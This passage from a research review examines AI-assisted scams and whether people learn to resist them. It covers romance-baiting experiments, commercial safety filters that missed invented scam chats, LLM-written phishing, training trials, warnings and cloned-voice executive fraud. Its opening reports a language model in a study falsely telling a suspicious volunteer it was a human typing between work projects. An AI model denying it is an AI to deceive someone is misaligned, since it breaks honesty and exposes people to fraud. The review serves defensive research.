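Some volunteers became suspicious but, like the Arup employee, let the deceiver reassure them. One wondered why a partner was always so nice and asked whether he was using AI to answer. The model replied that it was typing between work projects, and the volunteer believed it. When the model forgot a volunteer's name, it apologized for being forgetful, and the volunteer accepted the apology.

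After the researchers told the 22 volunteers that one of their two partners was a machine, 20 correctly said which. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight bias, the tendency to feel afterwards that one knew all along. That bias could have made the answer feel obvious, but it doesn't explain why so many people got it right, since only about 11 would have guessed correctly if they had noticed no difference between the partners. Under the standard formula for a choice between two options, 20 out of 22 corresponds to a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.9, twice that of the 2026 players of the voice game.

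So the conversations contained usable clues, but people put them together only when they had a reason to. Outside an experiment, nobody tells the target of a romance scam that exactly one of two new friends is a machine. Knowing which one is a machine would also help only a little, because a human scammer can take the target's money too.

Commercial safety filters didn't recognize the scam either. Gressel and colleagues ran 250 invented romance-baiting conversations through filters from OpenAI, Google and Meta, and the filters identified none of them as scams. OpenAI's filter flagged 18.8% of the conversations, but always for the wrong reason. In one case, it mistook affectionate teasing for harassment. The other two each flagged 2% or less, also for the wrong reasons.

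Meta's filter did catch other scams, flagging 98% of invented tax scams, which used threats, and 76% of scams in which a buyer pretends to have overpaid and demands the difference back. The romance conversations covered only the weeks before the scammer pushed the victim to invest, so they contained very little that looked like fraud, and a friend reading along might have missed it too. A language model wrote all 250 conversations, and human experts reviewed 40% of them, so real conversations may contain clues that these lacked.

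### Are people learning to resist these messages?

Most of these experiments tested people once or over a few days, so they show how many people a message fooled at the time, but not whether that number is falling.

The closest thing to a trend comes from Braunschweig, where the university had sent similar phishing emails in 2024. That year, 5.3% of academic staff clicked on one password email and 7.0% of other staff clicked on another, or 6.0% overall. In the later study, 4.1% of recipients clicked on the human-written password email. Czybik and colleagues think employees may be getting better at spotting generic phishing, but they note that more people may have been on holiday or had inactive accounts during the later study. The later email also went mostly to employees without public information online, who were slightly less likely to click than the others.

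If the employees did learn, they may have learned mainly to distrust emails about passwords. The automatically personalized emails, which told unfamiliar stories, still got more clicks than either of the 2024 emails.

Two experiments with the same lead author allow another rough comparison. In *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (2024), which had 112 participants, 19–28% clicked on ordinary phishing emails, 30–44% on emails written by GPT-4, and 69–79% on emails that followed an expert method. In the later experiment by Heiding and colleagues, the click rates were 12% for spam, 54% for automated emails and 54% for emails by experts. Taken at face value, people became harder to fool with human-written emails but easier to fool with machine-written ones.

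Two small groups of volunteers who received different emails are too little evidence to conclude that people's ability to recognize phishing has changed. The rise in the success of automated emails is more likely to reflect better models and more personal details. Heiding and colleagues judged that 71% of their newer automated emails needed no changes, compared with 25% of a batch from 2023.

Studies of ordinary phishing have followed the same people for longer. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) covers more than 13,000 simulated emails sent to employees during 2024, starting with a round before any training. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026), a review of simulated phishing campaigns, includes a study that tracked 1,278 employees for 12 months. No comparable study seems to have repeatedly tested the same people on messages written by language models.

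Being scammed once may not teach people to recognize the next scam. One volunteer in the Reuters test, an 85-year-old retired physician, said he had given his credit card details to a real phishing scam the previous Christmas. His bank blocked the $200 charge. In the test, he clicked on an offer of discounts for seniors and couldn't explain why. "I don't really need a discount," he told Reuters. The earlier scam had been about a delivery fee, so he may have learned to be careful only with messages about parcels.

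Even a steady fall in click rates would not prove that people had become better at recognizing phishing, because they might just have become more suspicious of all messages. The voice experiments can distinguish between these explanations, but the click tests can't, because none of them measured how often recipients ignored genuine messages.

A university that already runs phishing exercises could test fairly cheaply whether its employees are learning to recognize phishing written by language models. Each year it could send randomly chosen employees either a phishing email from an earlier year or one written by the newest models. It could also count how many employees open a genuine but unfamiliar invitation. If fewer people clicked on the old emails while the new ones worked as well as ever, employees would be learning, but too slowly to keep up with new models.

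## How much does training help, and how long does it last?

Many employers run phishing exercises and usually try to teach with them. The standard method is embedded training, which shows employees a lesson immediately after they click on a simulated phishing email, when they should be most willing to learn. These lessons have made little difference in the largest controlled trials in real workplaces, although early laboratory tests were encouraging.

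### A hospital trial with an untrained group

In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues analysed a trial of 19,789 employees at UC San Diego Health, a large American medical centre. In each of eight months in 2023, every employee received one of ten simulated phishing emails. The hospital had randomly divided the employees into five groups, which determined what happened if they clicked. The control group saw only an error page. Two groups saw written tips, either general or marked on the email that had just fooled them. The other two answered questions about a phishing email, either a general example or the one they had fallen for.

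On average, the click rate was 1.7 percentage points lower in the trained groups than in the control group. None of the four kinds of lesson was consistently the best. The table shows seven of the ten emails, with the four trained groups averaged.

| Subject of the email | Untrained employees who clicked | Trained employees who clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook password | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| Login problem | 3.4% | 1.1% |
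| Enrolment for benefits | 9.0% | 6.8% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.6% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 18.3% |
| Dress code | 30.0% | 27.1% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 30.8% |

The subject of the email mattered far more than the training. Untrained employees were 19 times as likely to click on the email about vacation policy as on the one about an Outlook password, and trained employees fell for the vacation email almost as often as untrained ones.

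The average benefit of 1.7 points probably understates how much a lesson helps someone who sees it, because employees in the trained groups got a lesson only after clicking. About 10% of all employees had clicked after the first month and 56% by the end. If around a third of the trained groups had seen a lesson at a typical point in the trial, and the lessons affected nobody else, the benefit for those people would be about five points. But an attacker can also target people who haven't had a lesson, and hundreds of employees who avoided the first seven emails clicked on the eighth.

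### Why the lessons do so little

Over half of the employees' training sessions ended within ten seconds, and 37% to 51%, depending on the kind of lesson, had a recorded time of zero, though software that blocks tracking may explain some of the zeros. Employees completed only 24% of the sessions. They completed first lessons about as often as later ones, so they don't seem to have grown tired of the training. In one laboratory study, by contrast, volunteers spent 15 minutes on their training, which may help explain why such studies found larger benefits.

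Employees who completed an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later email than employees who had received but not completed one. For example, if those who didn't complete a lesson clicked 15% of the time, those who did would click about 12.5% of the time.

This may be a selection effect, meaning that the two groups already differed before the lesson. The hospital assigned the lessons at random, but employees decided whether to finish them. Someone who answers every question about a phishing email is probably more careful with email in general, and might have clicked less anyway.

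Ho and colleagues give an argument against this explanation. If completing a lesson were only a sign of a careful person, employees who completed the written tips should also have clicked less, and they didn't. This is some evidence that the interactive lessons taught people something, but it isn't conclusive. Completing the written tips only required scrolling down and pressing a button, so it is a weaker sign of a careful person. Employees completed 33% of the sessions with general tips but only 16% of those with general questions. Ho and colleagues leave the question open.

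Forcing everyone to finish might not bring the same gain. Ho and colleagues cite a trial in which neither compulsory lessons nor rewards made training more effective. Their hospital requires a yearly online security course, which employees can't skip by closing a page. Those who had taken it within the past month clicked about as often as those who had last taken it more than a year earlier. The course probably doesn't help much, though it could also give protection that never fades, since there was no group that hadn't taken it.

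### Other workplace trials

An earlier trial had an even less encouraging result. Over 15 months starting in July 2019, Lain and colleagues sent eight simulated phishing emails to more than 14,000 employees of a large organization. Those in the training group who clicked saw a page of advice with an optional exercise. Ho and colleagues report that the trained employees went on to click more often than an untrained control group.

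In a later, smaller trial by the same team, training reduced clicking slightly, but employees who received only an email warning them of the consequences of failing again did just as well. So the useful part of a lesson may be the reminder that phishing exists. This would fit the hospital trial, where trained employees who closed the training page immediately still learned that an email had fooled them, while the control group saw an unexplained error.

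Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, tested mandatory training given before any phishing email arrived. At an American financial technology company, about 6,000 employees watched videos and took a quiz, and another 6,000 also practised on sample emails. A control group of 462 had no training until after the test. Each employee then received one simulated phishing email within three months. The click rate was 10.5% among trained employees and 9.8% among untrained ones.

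This result is consistent with the small benefit at the hospital. The trial had so few untrained employees that the true effect could plausibly be anything from a reduction of about 2 points to an increase of about 3.5. The trial still makes a large benefit unlikely, at least on average and for emails sent up to three months later.

The company's security staff had also graded the emails by difficulty, using a scale from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. An email is hard if it has few visible flaws and fits the recipient's ordinary work. Employees clicked on 7.0% of the easy emails, 8.7% of the medium ones and 15.0% of the hard ones.

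Training may have helped with the hard emails. The difference between trained and untrained employees was nine to ten points more favourable to training for hard emails than for easy ones. Rozema and Davis don't count this as a significant result, although a pattern this strong would arise by chance only about 1.4% of the time. Probably fewer than 200 untrained employees received a hard email, so the finding needs repeating. If confirmed, it would be valuable because language models can cheaply produce emails without the usual flaws. Rozema and Davis question whether the difficulty scale will still be useful for such emails, since it relies partly on counting flaws.

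Trained employees didn't report phishing significantly more often either (9.7%, compared with 8.9%). But a company doesn't need everyone to report. Of 17 emails that employees both reported and clicked on, nine were reported before the first click, typically by about half an hour. A security team that reacted within that time could have removed those emails before anyone clicked.

### A fall from 8.5% to about 4%

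*Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, the study of simulated phishing during 2024, reached a much more favourable conclusion. Its participants were about 1,300 employees of 20 companies in one European group. Anyone who clicked, opened an attachment or entered data had to complete a short lesson before returning to work. In January, before the training began, 8.5% of the emails succeeded. The rate fell to 2.8% in August and averaged 4.2% in the last three months of the year.

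Nobody can tell how much of this fall came from the training, because there was no untrained group. An email that appeared to come from Jira, a program for tracking work, succeeded 36% of the time, while a fake delivery notice fooled nobody. If the later months had a larger share of unconvincing emails, the rate would have fallen without any learning. The emails about Black Friday and the end-of-year holidays, for instance, presumably went out near the end of the year and succeeded only 1.6% and 2.3% of the time.

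The hospital's control group shows how large this problem can be. Those employees received no lessons after clicking, and 31% of them clicked on the email about vacation policy, compared with 3.4% on the one about a login problem. A company that sent the first email in January and the second in December could have reported a fall of almost 90% in its click rate.

Summer leave probably also contributed to the August figure, since about a quarter of the employees were away in any given week and many emails went unread. The paper compares the final rate with an industry average of 4.1%. That average comes from KnowBe4, a company that sells training, and covers organizations that already train their staff, so it doesn't show what happens without training.

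The paper also reports that about 70% of the people who fell for one email didn't fall for another. It wrongly concludes that employees who failed once and took the lesson were 70% less likely to fail again. Most people wouldn't have fallen for a second email even without the lesson. Each employee received about ten emails, and 5.1% of all emails succeeded. If everyone had clicked at random at that rate and learned nothing, about 78% of those who clicked at all would have done so only once.

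New hires provide better evidence that people learn something. When groups of them joined, they made up less than 10% of the staff but about 25% of the people fooled, so they were roughly three times as likely as their colleagues to fall for an email. They had already passed an introductory security course, so that course wasn't enough. Longer-serving employees may have learned from the exercises, or just known what the company's real emails looked like.

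### Who clicks again

Companies often keep lists of employees who repeatedly click on phishing emails. *Research Note—Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) examined whether such people have a lasting tendency to click or whether clicking once makes them more likely to do it again. It used the records of 17 phishing exercises at an American university between 2016 and 2020, which cover 192,840 emails sent to 19,341 employees. Employees who had clicked on one email clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for those who hadn't.

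Hydari and colleagues made two adjustments to find out how much of this gap came from the earlier click. For the first, they used each employee's earlier clicks and reports to estimate how likely that person was to click on a given email. They then gave more weight to surprising cases, such as a click by someone who had rarely clicked before. After weighting, people who clicked and people who didn't had similar histories, which makes it fairer to compare what they did next.

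The second adjustment accounts for lasting differences between people that their recent record doesn't capture. It estimates each person's general tendency to click from factors such as their department, their job and whether they clicked on the first email they ever received. The analysis then compares people with similar estimated tendencies.

Before either adjustment, people who click on one email are 11.6 points more likely to click on the next. The second adjustment alone reduces this difference to 1.4 points, and both together reduce it to 7.1. Hydari and colleagues treat 1.4 and 7.1 as the lower and upper limits of the real effect.

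They conclude that 85–90% of repeat clicking reflects who people are. That share depends on the effect being at its lower limit. If the effect is 7.1 points, their main estimate, lasting differences and past records together explain only about 40% of the original 11.6 points. A company would then have good reason to prevent the first click, instead of concentrating only on employees prone to clicking.

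These results don't show that the lessons did harm. Everyone at the university who clicked was sent to a lesson, so the analysis can't separate the effect of the lesson from the effect of clicking. The hospital trial could separate them because people in its control group who clicked got no lesson. The lessons helped slightly in that trial.

An earlier click had a larger effect when the next email used the same kind of persuasion. Hydari and colleagues labelled each email by whether it used authority, urgency, money, curiosity or references to the university's own affairs. Clicking on one email raised the chance of clicking on the next by 4.1 percentage points if the two had none of these in common, and by 11.1 points if they had exactly the same ones.

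Employees who had fallen for an urgent request were especially likely to fall for the next one. If people learned from a lure to recognize similar ones, one would expect the opposite, as with the minnows that had learned to fear one kind of trout and also hid from another. Perhaps people strengthen a habit of responding to a certain kind of message each time they fall for one. Some people may also have always had a weakness for free offers, and others for orders from a superior, which the adjustment for a general tendency to click would miss.

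Some lesson pages seemed to work better than others. When the page explained the emotions or mental shortcuts that the email exploited, the effect of an earlier click fell from 6.2 points to 1.3, and when it also urged people to report phishing, the effect almost disappeared. Pages that marked the warning signs in the email did slightly worse than pages that didn't. But the university didn't assign the pages at random. It used the emotional explanations only after emails that played on curiosity, and those emails had led to less repeat clicking in general, so the improvement may have come from the emails rather than the lessons.

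Employees who spent at least 20 seconds on the training page were slightly more likely to click next time than those who left within ten seconds. Hydari and colleagues suggest that a friendly page with no penalty teaches people that clicking is safe. Another possible reason is that people curious enough to read the page are also curious enough to open the next link.

### Practising on mock scams

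Training can also let people practise on harmless versions of a scam before they meet a real one. Robb and Wendel (2021), in *Assessing Vulnerability to Social Security Scams*, tested a session of about four and a half minutes on American adults. Participants judged whether six messages claiming to come from the Social Security Administration, the US agency that pays state pensions, were real. Half were fake. After each judgement, participants learned the right answer and were shown what to check, such as the address behind a link. Three other groups read tips, the agency's existing warnings, or an unrelated text about internet addiction.

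Days later, 712 people judged 12 new messages, seven of them fake. Those who had practised got 8.9 right on average, and those who had read the unrelated text got 8.1. The written tips and the agency's warnings made no detectable difference.

People who had practised also became less suspicious of genuine messages. On average, they accepted 1.81 fakes instead of 2.24, and rejected 1.26 genuine messages instead of 1.65. By a rough calculation from these averages, their sensitivity to the difference between fake and genuine messages (d′) rose from 0.91 to 1.32, while their bias towards either answer (the response criterion) stayed close to zero. Many other kinds of training fail to improve people's ability to tell the two apart. The improvement here may have come from practising on genuine messages as well as fakes.

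The benefit carried over to emails from senders who hadn't appeared in the training, including Amazon and the Red Cross, but not to text messages. This is probably because participants had learned to check links and the technical details of where an email came from, which most messaging apps don't show. *People Can Spot a Scam After Seeing Fakes*, an article about the study from the Center for Retirement Research at Boston College, suggests trying a version with text messages for young adults, who were among the most easily fooled.

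A second test, with 533 people, used a working email program that looked different from the training. About two weeks after practising, participants still did better than the control group, with 8.1 right answers compared with 7.4. But they knew they were looking for fakes, unlike people reading their ordinary email. Similar practice didn't stop the financial technology company's employees from clicking. Practice may teach people to recognize phishing when they are asked to, but not lead them to check for it on a busy day.

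*ScamPilot* (Hoffman, Peng and colleagues, 2026) used language models to simulate a longer scam. One model played a scammer pretending to be a relative in trouble, and another played the trusting target. In the main version, participants answered quiz questions about the scammer's tactics and advised the target what to do. Other groups did only one of these tasks, and a control group read a conversation about credit card theft.

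Immediately afterwards, all 150 participants judged new conversations like those in the training, then said how they would respond to less familiar situations. Higher scores in the table are better, and scores can range from −18 to 18 for the conversations and from 4 to 28 for the situations.

| Group | Similar scams | Similar genuine conversations | Less familiar scams | Less familiar genuine situations |
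|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 9.3 | 1.4 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Quiz | 6.8 | 1.0 | 26.0 | 15.9 |
| Advice | 11.2 | −2.3 | 27.1 | 14.1 |
| Quiz and advice | 10.1 | 0.3 | 26.9 | 15.7 |

Hoffman and colleagues report that taking a quiz and giving advice together improved scam recognition by 8%. For the similar scams, that difference from the control group could easily be due to chance. The evidence is better for the less familiar scams. Both groups that gave advice scored significantly higher on these than the control group, although a second statistical test, better suited to the data, fell just short of significance.

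The training may mainly have made people more suspicious. The two groups that gave advice scored highest on scams and lowest on genuine conversations. No trained group beat the control group on the combined score for scams and genuine conversations. In the less familiar situations, all four groups' combined scores were within about 1.5 points of each other. The losses on genuine conversations were not statistically significant, but the groups averaged fewer than 40 people, so the trial could easily have missed a real loss.

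People were also poor judges of which training worked. The quiz group rated its training as the most effective of the four, but scored lowest on similar scams.

Trainers could update a simulated scam quickly. Hoffman and colleagues expect that adapting it to other types of scam would require only new quiz questions and slightly different instructions to the models, but they have tested it only with impersonation scams.

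### How soon people forget

Much of what people learn about phishing fades within months. Ho and colleagues describe several studies in which security quiz scores rose after training but four to five months later were no higher than before. In another study, the improvement from a single session was gone after one month.

Robb and Wendel's results suggest that some of the loss happens within days. They randomly assigned people to be invited to take the test either three or ten days after the training, though people then chose when to respond. Those who took it after about 3.5 days gave 1.1 more right answers than the control group, and those who took it after about 11.5 days gave 0.56 more. Chance could explain the difference between the two groups, but a further test after four weeks no longer showed a significant benefit.

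A follow-up by Marti DeLiema and the same two researchers found similar results. People who had practised opened fewer suspicious links and still trusted genuine messages, but the benefit declined after two weeks, according to *Yes, You Can be Trained to Detect Imposter Scams* from the Center for Retirement Research at Boston College.

People who learned to spot faked faces, by contrast, kept most of their gains for five months. A flaw in a picture may be easier to remember than a routine for checking emails, which takes effort every time.

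Forgetting could partly explain why training failed at the financial technology company, where some employees received their test email weeks or months after practising. It can't explain the results of the yearly hospital course, because even employees who had taken it within the past month clicked as often as everyone else.

If the benefit of practice lasts two to four weeks, a yearly course leaves people without it for most of the year. A monthly session as short as Robb and Wendel's would take less than an hour a year, and trainers could base each one on scammers' latest methods. Neither Robb and Wendel nor Hoffman and colleagues tested whether repeated sessions keep scores up, or whether people who practise this way lose less money.

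## Do lessons spread among people before the scam changes?

Most people who face a new scam have had no training for it. Some learn by losing money, and others hear about the scam from a friend or a public warning. Learning either way takes time, and the scam may have changed by then.

### Do victims learn from their own loss?

About 24% of US adults told Gallup that a scammer had tricked them out of money at some point in their adult lives, and 10% said it had happened more than once. That 10% is far higher than the roughly 3% we would expect if everyone faced the same risk and one loss didn't affect the chance of another.

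This doesn't necessarily mean that victims fail to learn. Some people are more exposed all along, for example because they have lived longer or shop online more. Criminals also go back to people who have paid before, and trade their names on "sucker lists".

The most detailed evidence comes from scammers' own records. Langton, Preble and colleagues (2023), in *Mass Marketing Elder Fraud Intervention*, analysed customer databases that US postal inspectors had seized from four mail-fraud businesses. Between 1999 and 2018, 1.38 million people paid these businesses in response to letters from supposed psychics or about fake prizes. About 62% of those people paid more than once. The 9% who paid more than 20 times supplied 62% of the money, while the 38% who paid once lost an average of $22 and supplied 3%.

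People who paid only once may have learned from it, but the records can't show this, because some may have moved, died, or never realized that the letter was a fraud.

Repeat payments are just as hard to interpret, because they depend on how many letters a person gets. Langton and colleagues interviewed three former victims and two adult children of victims, most of whom described three to five scam letters a day. In the databases, people who had already paid at least 20 times paid again after about 20 days. Someone who gets three to five letters per delivery day would receive roughly 50 to 85 in that time, so even a chronic victim might throw away about 98% of them, although some of these people probably also paid scammers outside the four businesses.

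The average gap between payments shrank from 201 days at first to 20 days later on, but this does not necessarily mean that victims became easier to scam. Only people who pay often reach a twentieth payment, so the later average mostly reflects their short gaps. The scammers may also have written more often to people who kept paying. One former victim said a scammer stopped writing after the victim ignored a letter or two.

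Being singled out by criminals can't fully explain why some people are fooled repeatedly, though, because some remain easier to fool whether or not they are targeted. In the university phishing exercises that Hydari and colleagues studied, people who had clicked once were more likely to click on the next email, a comparison that doesn't depend on how many emails each person got.

Scammers can use a victim's knowledge that they were defrauded to start another scam. In a recovery scam, the scammer poses as someone who can get the lost money back, such as an investigator, and asks for a fee or account details. *Love as Bait*, a review of research on romance scams, describes this as a common way to target the same person again. Another is to admit the fraud but claim to have fallen in love along the way. There are many potential targets, because two-thirds of the victims in Gallup's survey got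 none of their money back.

Victims often become more careful in general. Gallup reports that some buy less online or avoid unfamiliar businesses. One woman who lost money through a social media advertisement was afraid to order her daughter's birthday jewellery from another site. Her caution may protect her, but it resembles the suspicion of people who doubt every voice more than an improved ability to tell a fraudulent shop from an honest one.

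### Whom victims tell

Other people can learn from a victim's loss only if the victim talks about it. Three recent American surveys asked victims whom they had told. AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research organization NORC, published one of them, *Fifty-eight percent of adults report receiving scam attempts daily* (2026). AARP, an advocacy group for older people, published another, *4 in 10 Older Americans Have Lost Money to Fraud*.

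| Whom victims told | Gallup | AP-NORC | AARP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank or card company | 55% | 58% | – |
| Payment app | 25% | – | – |
| Platform where the scam took place | – | 45% | – |
| Local or state authorities | 18% | 28% | 25% |
| Federal authorities | 13% | 15% | 14% |
| Friends, family or others, as a warning | – | – | 43% |

Of the three surveys, Gallup's counted only scams in 2025 that cost someone money, while the other two included people who had lost personal information. Even so, in all three, about one victim in seven reported the scam to federal authorities. Banks hear from more than half of victims, so they have a much better chance of spotting a new scam early, but a report to a bank doesn't warn the victim's neighbours.

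Most victims who don't report a scam think that reporting is pointless. Of those in Gallup's survey who had told no organization, 75% didn't expect to get their money back and 64% didn't think a report would prevent future scams. Another common reason, given by 58%, was not knowing where to report. Claims Journal's *Americans Are Inundated With Scams. Why Do So Few Victims Report Them?* (2026) reports that 55% of adults in the AP-NORC poll were very confident that they could report a scam to their bank, but only about a quarter felt the same about state or federal law enforcement. Victims' doubts about reporting have some basis, since 53% of those who did report were dissatisfied with the outcome.

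Shame also keeps people quiet. The mail-fraud victims whom Langton and colleagues interviewed had told few people or nobody. Some were embarrassed, and others were still waiting for their winnings and didn't want anyone to talk them out of it. One adult child found out only while helping a parent with estate planning. DeLiema, Gao and colleagues (2024) note in *Who Experiences Mass Marketing Fraud in America?* that older victims are less likely than younger ones to disclose what happened, so lessons may spread least among the people whom grandparent scams target. Fear of the law can also keep victims quiet. A young woman whom Gallup interviewed worried that the police would charge her for her part in a scam that had used her as a fake "secret shopper".

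In AARP's survey, only 43% of victims had warned someone else, but scams are now so common that many people hear about them anyway. In the AP-NORC poll, 51% of adults knew someone who had lost money to a scam. Nobody seems to have tested whether those people are harder to fool.

### Do warnings reduce losses?

People who know about fraud seem to escape it more often. *In their own words* reports on a survey of people whom fraudsters had tried to deceive. Of those who drew on knowledge of fraud during the attempt, 15.3% became victims, compared with 35.6% of those who didn't. But people have to be at least a little suspicious before they think of fraud, so part of the difference may come from suspicion rather than knowledge.

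An experiment with mail-fraud victims gives firmer evidence. Postal inspectors had intercepted payments on their way to scammers, and Langton and colleagues randomly divided the senders' addresses into three groups. One group got no warning, another got a letter explaining that they had paid a scammer and how to recognize similar mail, and the third got the same letter plus brochures and flyers over several weeks. The final sample was 2,253 addresses.

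During the next four months, inspectors caught new payments from 28.6% of the addresses that had received no warning, 26.2% of those that had received one letter and 23.5% of those that had received the series. The single letter's apparent effect could easily be due to chance. The series probably helped, by between one and ten percentage points, although people were still receiving the mailings for part of those four months.

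The amount of money lost probably fell by a smaller percentage than the number of people paying. Three-quarters of the addresses belonged to long-standing victims, who already appeared in the seized databases. Among these victims, 17.7% of those sent no warning paid exactly once during the four months, compared with 11.7% of those sent the series. The share who paid six or more times was 1.9% without a warning and 2.4% with the series. So the mailings may have stopped some occasional payers but not the heaviest ones, who account for most of the money.

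Other warnings have had mixed results. Jensen and colleagues (2024) studied a message about fraud sent to 11,447 Danish bank customers aged 40 and over, and found no effect on how many later became victims. Scheibe and colleagues (2014) had volunteers phone vulnerable consumers to warn them about a scam. Two or four weeks later, a former telemarketer rang the same people and offered them an invented government grant. Some had been warned about this scam and others about a different one. Both warnings made people less likely to engage with the caller after two weeks, but only the warning about a different scam still worked after four.

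That last result is odd and may not hold up, but the two-week result is encouraging. If a warning about one scam protects people against another, officials can warn people before they know exactly what the next script will be. However, none of these experiments used cloned voices or text from a language model.

### A model of scammers and victims

Some researchers doubt that teaching potential victims is the best use of effort. Tijani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Disrupting the scammer lifecycle*, adapted the kind of model that epidemiologists use for infections. It divides the population into five groups:

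- susceptible people (S);
- victims (V);
- recovered victims, who resist scams for a while (R);
- active scammers (A);
- removed scammers, whom the police have caught.

Susceptible people become victims at a rate βSA, which grows with the number of people who can fall for a scam and the number of scammers. Victims recover at rate γ, and recovered victims become susceptible again at rate σ. A few victims turn into scammers themselves, at rate ψ. Active scammers recruit others at rate δ, quit at rate μ and go to jail at rate λ, so their number changes like this:

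change in A = δA − μA − λA + ψV

The model's reproduction number, written R₀, is the threshold for whether scamming can sustain itself in a population of N people:

R₀ = βψN / [(γ + ψ)(μ + λ − δ)]

Scamming persists if R₀ is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. Tijani and colleagues fitted the seven rates to monthly fraud reports from Canadian provinces between January 2021 and March 2025, then calculated how much a small change in each would alter R₀. A 1% rise in recruitment raises R₀ by about 4%. A 1% rise in quitting or in arrests lowers it by about 2.5%, while a 1% fall in susceptibility (β) lowers it by only 1%. They conclude that scams spread mainly because of what happens to scammers, not because of how easily people fall victim.

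This conclusion follows largely from the model's assumption that scammers recruit at the same rate however many victims they find, so their numbers would barely fall if the public refused to pay. But scammers need income, and fewer people would join or stay if scams stopped paying. If recruitment were proportional to susceptibility, then with the same fitted rates, a 1% fall in susceptibility would lower R₀ by about 5%, more than the effect of cutting recruitment directly.

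The large effect of recruitment also depends on a small difference between uncertain numbers. In the fitted model, scammers leave at a combined rate of 0.0326 and recruit at 0.0261, and the formula for R₀ uses the difference, 0.0065. A small change in either rate would therefore change that difference by a large proportion. The plausible ranges for the three rates are so wide that recruitment could exceed departures, in which case the formula would no longer make sense.

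R₀ counts complete cycles, in which a scammer creates a victim who becomes a scammer, rather than the number of people who lose money. At the fitted rates, only about one victim in 15,000 becomes a scammer, so R₀ could be below 1 even if each scammer and his recruits cheated thousands of people.

Tijani and colleagues found a different pattern when they looked at victims directly. They ran the model 2,500 times with widely varying rates, each time adding up the size of the victim group over about four years. Recruitment and quitting had no detectable effect on this total, arrests had a very small effect, and susceptibility had a weak effect in the expected direction. The rate at which victims became scammers had by far the strongest effect. Raising it lowered the total because those people left the victim group. We can infer little about Canada from this result because some runs set that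 rate thousands of times higher than the fitted value.

Arresting scammers may still be the better policy, because it reduces the number of attempts whether or not anyone learns. But this model can't show whether it is, since it leaves out most ways of learning. In the model, people become resistant only after losing money, never because a friend or an advertisement warned them, and the scam never changes.

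### How long learning by experience would take

A rough calculation shows how slowly a person might learn to recognize cloned voices from her own calls alone, and so how much other people could help. In the voice-listening game, players' accuracy levelled off after about 20 judgements with immediate feedback. If a person needed 20 cloned calls to learn as much, got one a year, and always found out afterwards that it was a clone, she would need 20 years to improve her accuracy by about four percentage points. This assumes that she forgets nothing and that clones never improve.

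The game also included genuine clips, so ordinary phone calls might provide some of the practice. Then 10 to 13 clones could be enough, but that would still take over a decade. The other assumptions are optimistic. Most people don't get a confirmed cloned call every year, and the benefits of practice can fade within weeks. People also don't always learn from feedback, as Hashmi and colleagues found with faked videos.

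Now suppose each of her friends also gets one such call a year, and 43% of them tell her about it, the same as the share of victims in AARP's survey who warned others.

| Sources of examples | Examples a year | Average wait for the first | Time to reach 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her own calls | 1 | 12 months | 20 years |
| Her own calls and 10 friends | 5.3 | 2.3 months | 3.8 years |
| Her own calls and 50 friends | 22.5 | 16 days | 11 months |

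The last column overstates the benefit of word of mouth, because a friend's story doesn't let her hear the voice. It can still teach her how the scam works: a relative in trouble, a demand for money, and a reason not to tell anyone. She may need only one story to learn this, so the wait for the first example matters more than the time to reach 20 examples. With 10 friends, she would have a usable lesson within a few months instead of a year.

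Stories from people who lost money would reach her much more slowly. Going by Gallup's figures for 2025, about 0.7% of adults a year lose money to a scam they believe used AI (12% of the 5.8% who lost money to any scam). At that rate, someone with 50 friends would wait nearly seven years on average for one of them to describe such a loss, and someone with 10 friends would wait more than 30. Lessons can therefore spread quickly only if people who hung up on a scammer also talk about it, or if the news reports what happened to strangers.

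Public information can spread a simple rule widely. In AARP's survey, 82% of adults knew that a demand for gift cards to settle an urgent financial problem is a common scam tactic. The survey didn't measure how long the rule took to spread, or how many of those adults would remember it during a call from someone posing as a frightened grandson.

### How often scammers change the script

Whether a lesson spreads in time depends on which part of the scam it covers. The tools change quickly, and newer fakes may not have the flaws that gave away older ones. Someone who took only four years to learn how cloned voices sound would probably be learning from voices that scammers no longer used.

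Scam stories can last much longer. The four mail-fraud businesses relied on stories about psychics and prizes for most of two decades. Of 2,857 addresses from which people later mailed money to scammers, 70% already appeared in the databases that ended in 2018. Many of these households were probably still falling for similar letters at least three years later, although some of the matches could be due to new residents.

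These businesses may not be typical, since investigators caught them partly because they lasted so long. The businesses may also have rewritten individual letters many times while keeping the same theme. Scammers can also move to another channel quickly when they have to. The US Postal Inspection Service saw less scam mail during the pandemic, when international post slowed and many scammers switched to other methods. No comparable records seem to exist for AI-enabled scams, so nobody can say whether a typical script for a cloned-voice call lasts for weeks or years.

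People have more time to learn to recognize a script that scammers use for a long time, but scammers don't need to fool many people. The four mail-fraud businesses took in $347 million from fewer than 1% of American adults.

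## How do companies and families check identity when voices and faces can be faked?

Someone who can't tell that a voice is cloned can still check who is calling, for example by hanging up and calling the real person. Companies have strong reasons to require such checks, because one faked call from an executive can cost them millions. Several of these calls have been publicly described in detail since 2019, and the voice or face was rarely what made employees suspicious.

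### Faked executive calls since 2019

The earliest known case involved the UK energy firm mentioned above. In March 2019, its chief executive took a call from a man who sounded like his boss at the German parent company, down to the slight accent. The caller wanted €220,000 ($243,000) sent to a Hungarian supplier within an hour, and the chief executive paid. According to The Wall Street Journal's *Fraudsters Used AI to Mimic CEO’s Voice in Unusual Cybercrime Case* (2019), the criminals called again to say that the parent company had reimbursed the money, then a third time to ask for another payment. By then the chief executive had noticed that the reimbursement hadn't arrived and that the latest call came from an Austrian number, so he refused.

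The first payment had already moved to Mexico and elsewhere, but the firm's insurer covered the whole claim. The evidence that the criminals used AI also comes from the insurer. Its fraud expert believed they had used commercial voice software, and found that one such program made a realistic copy of his own voice.

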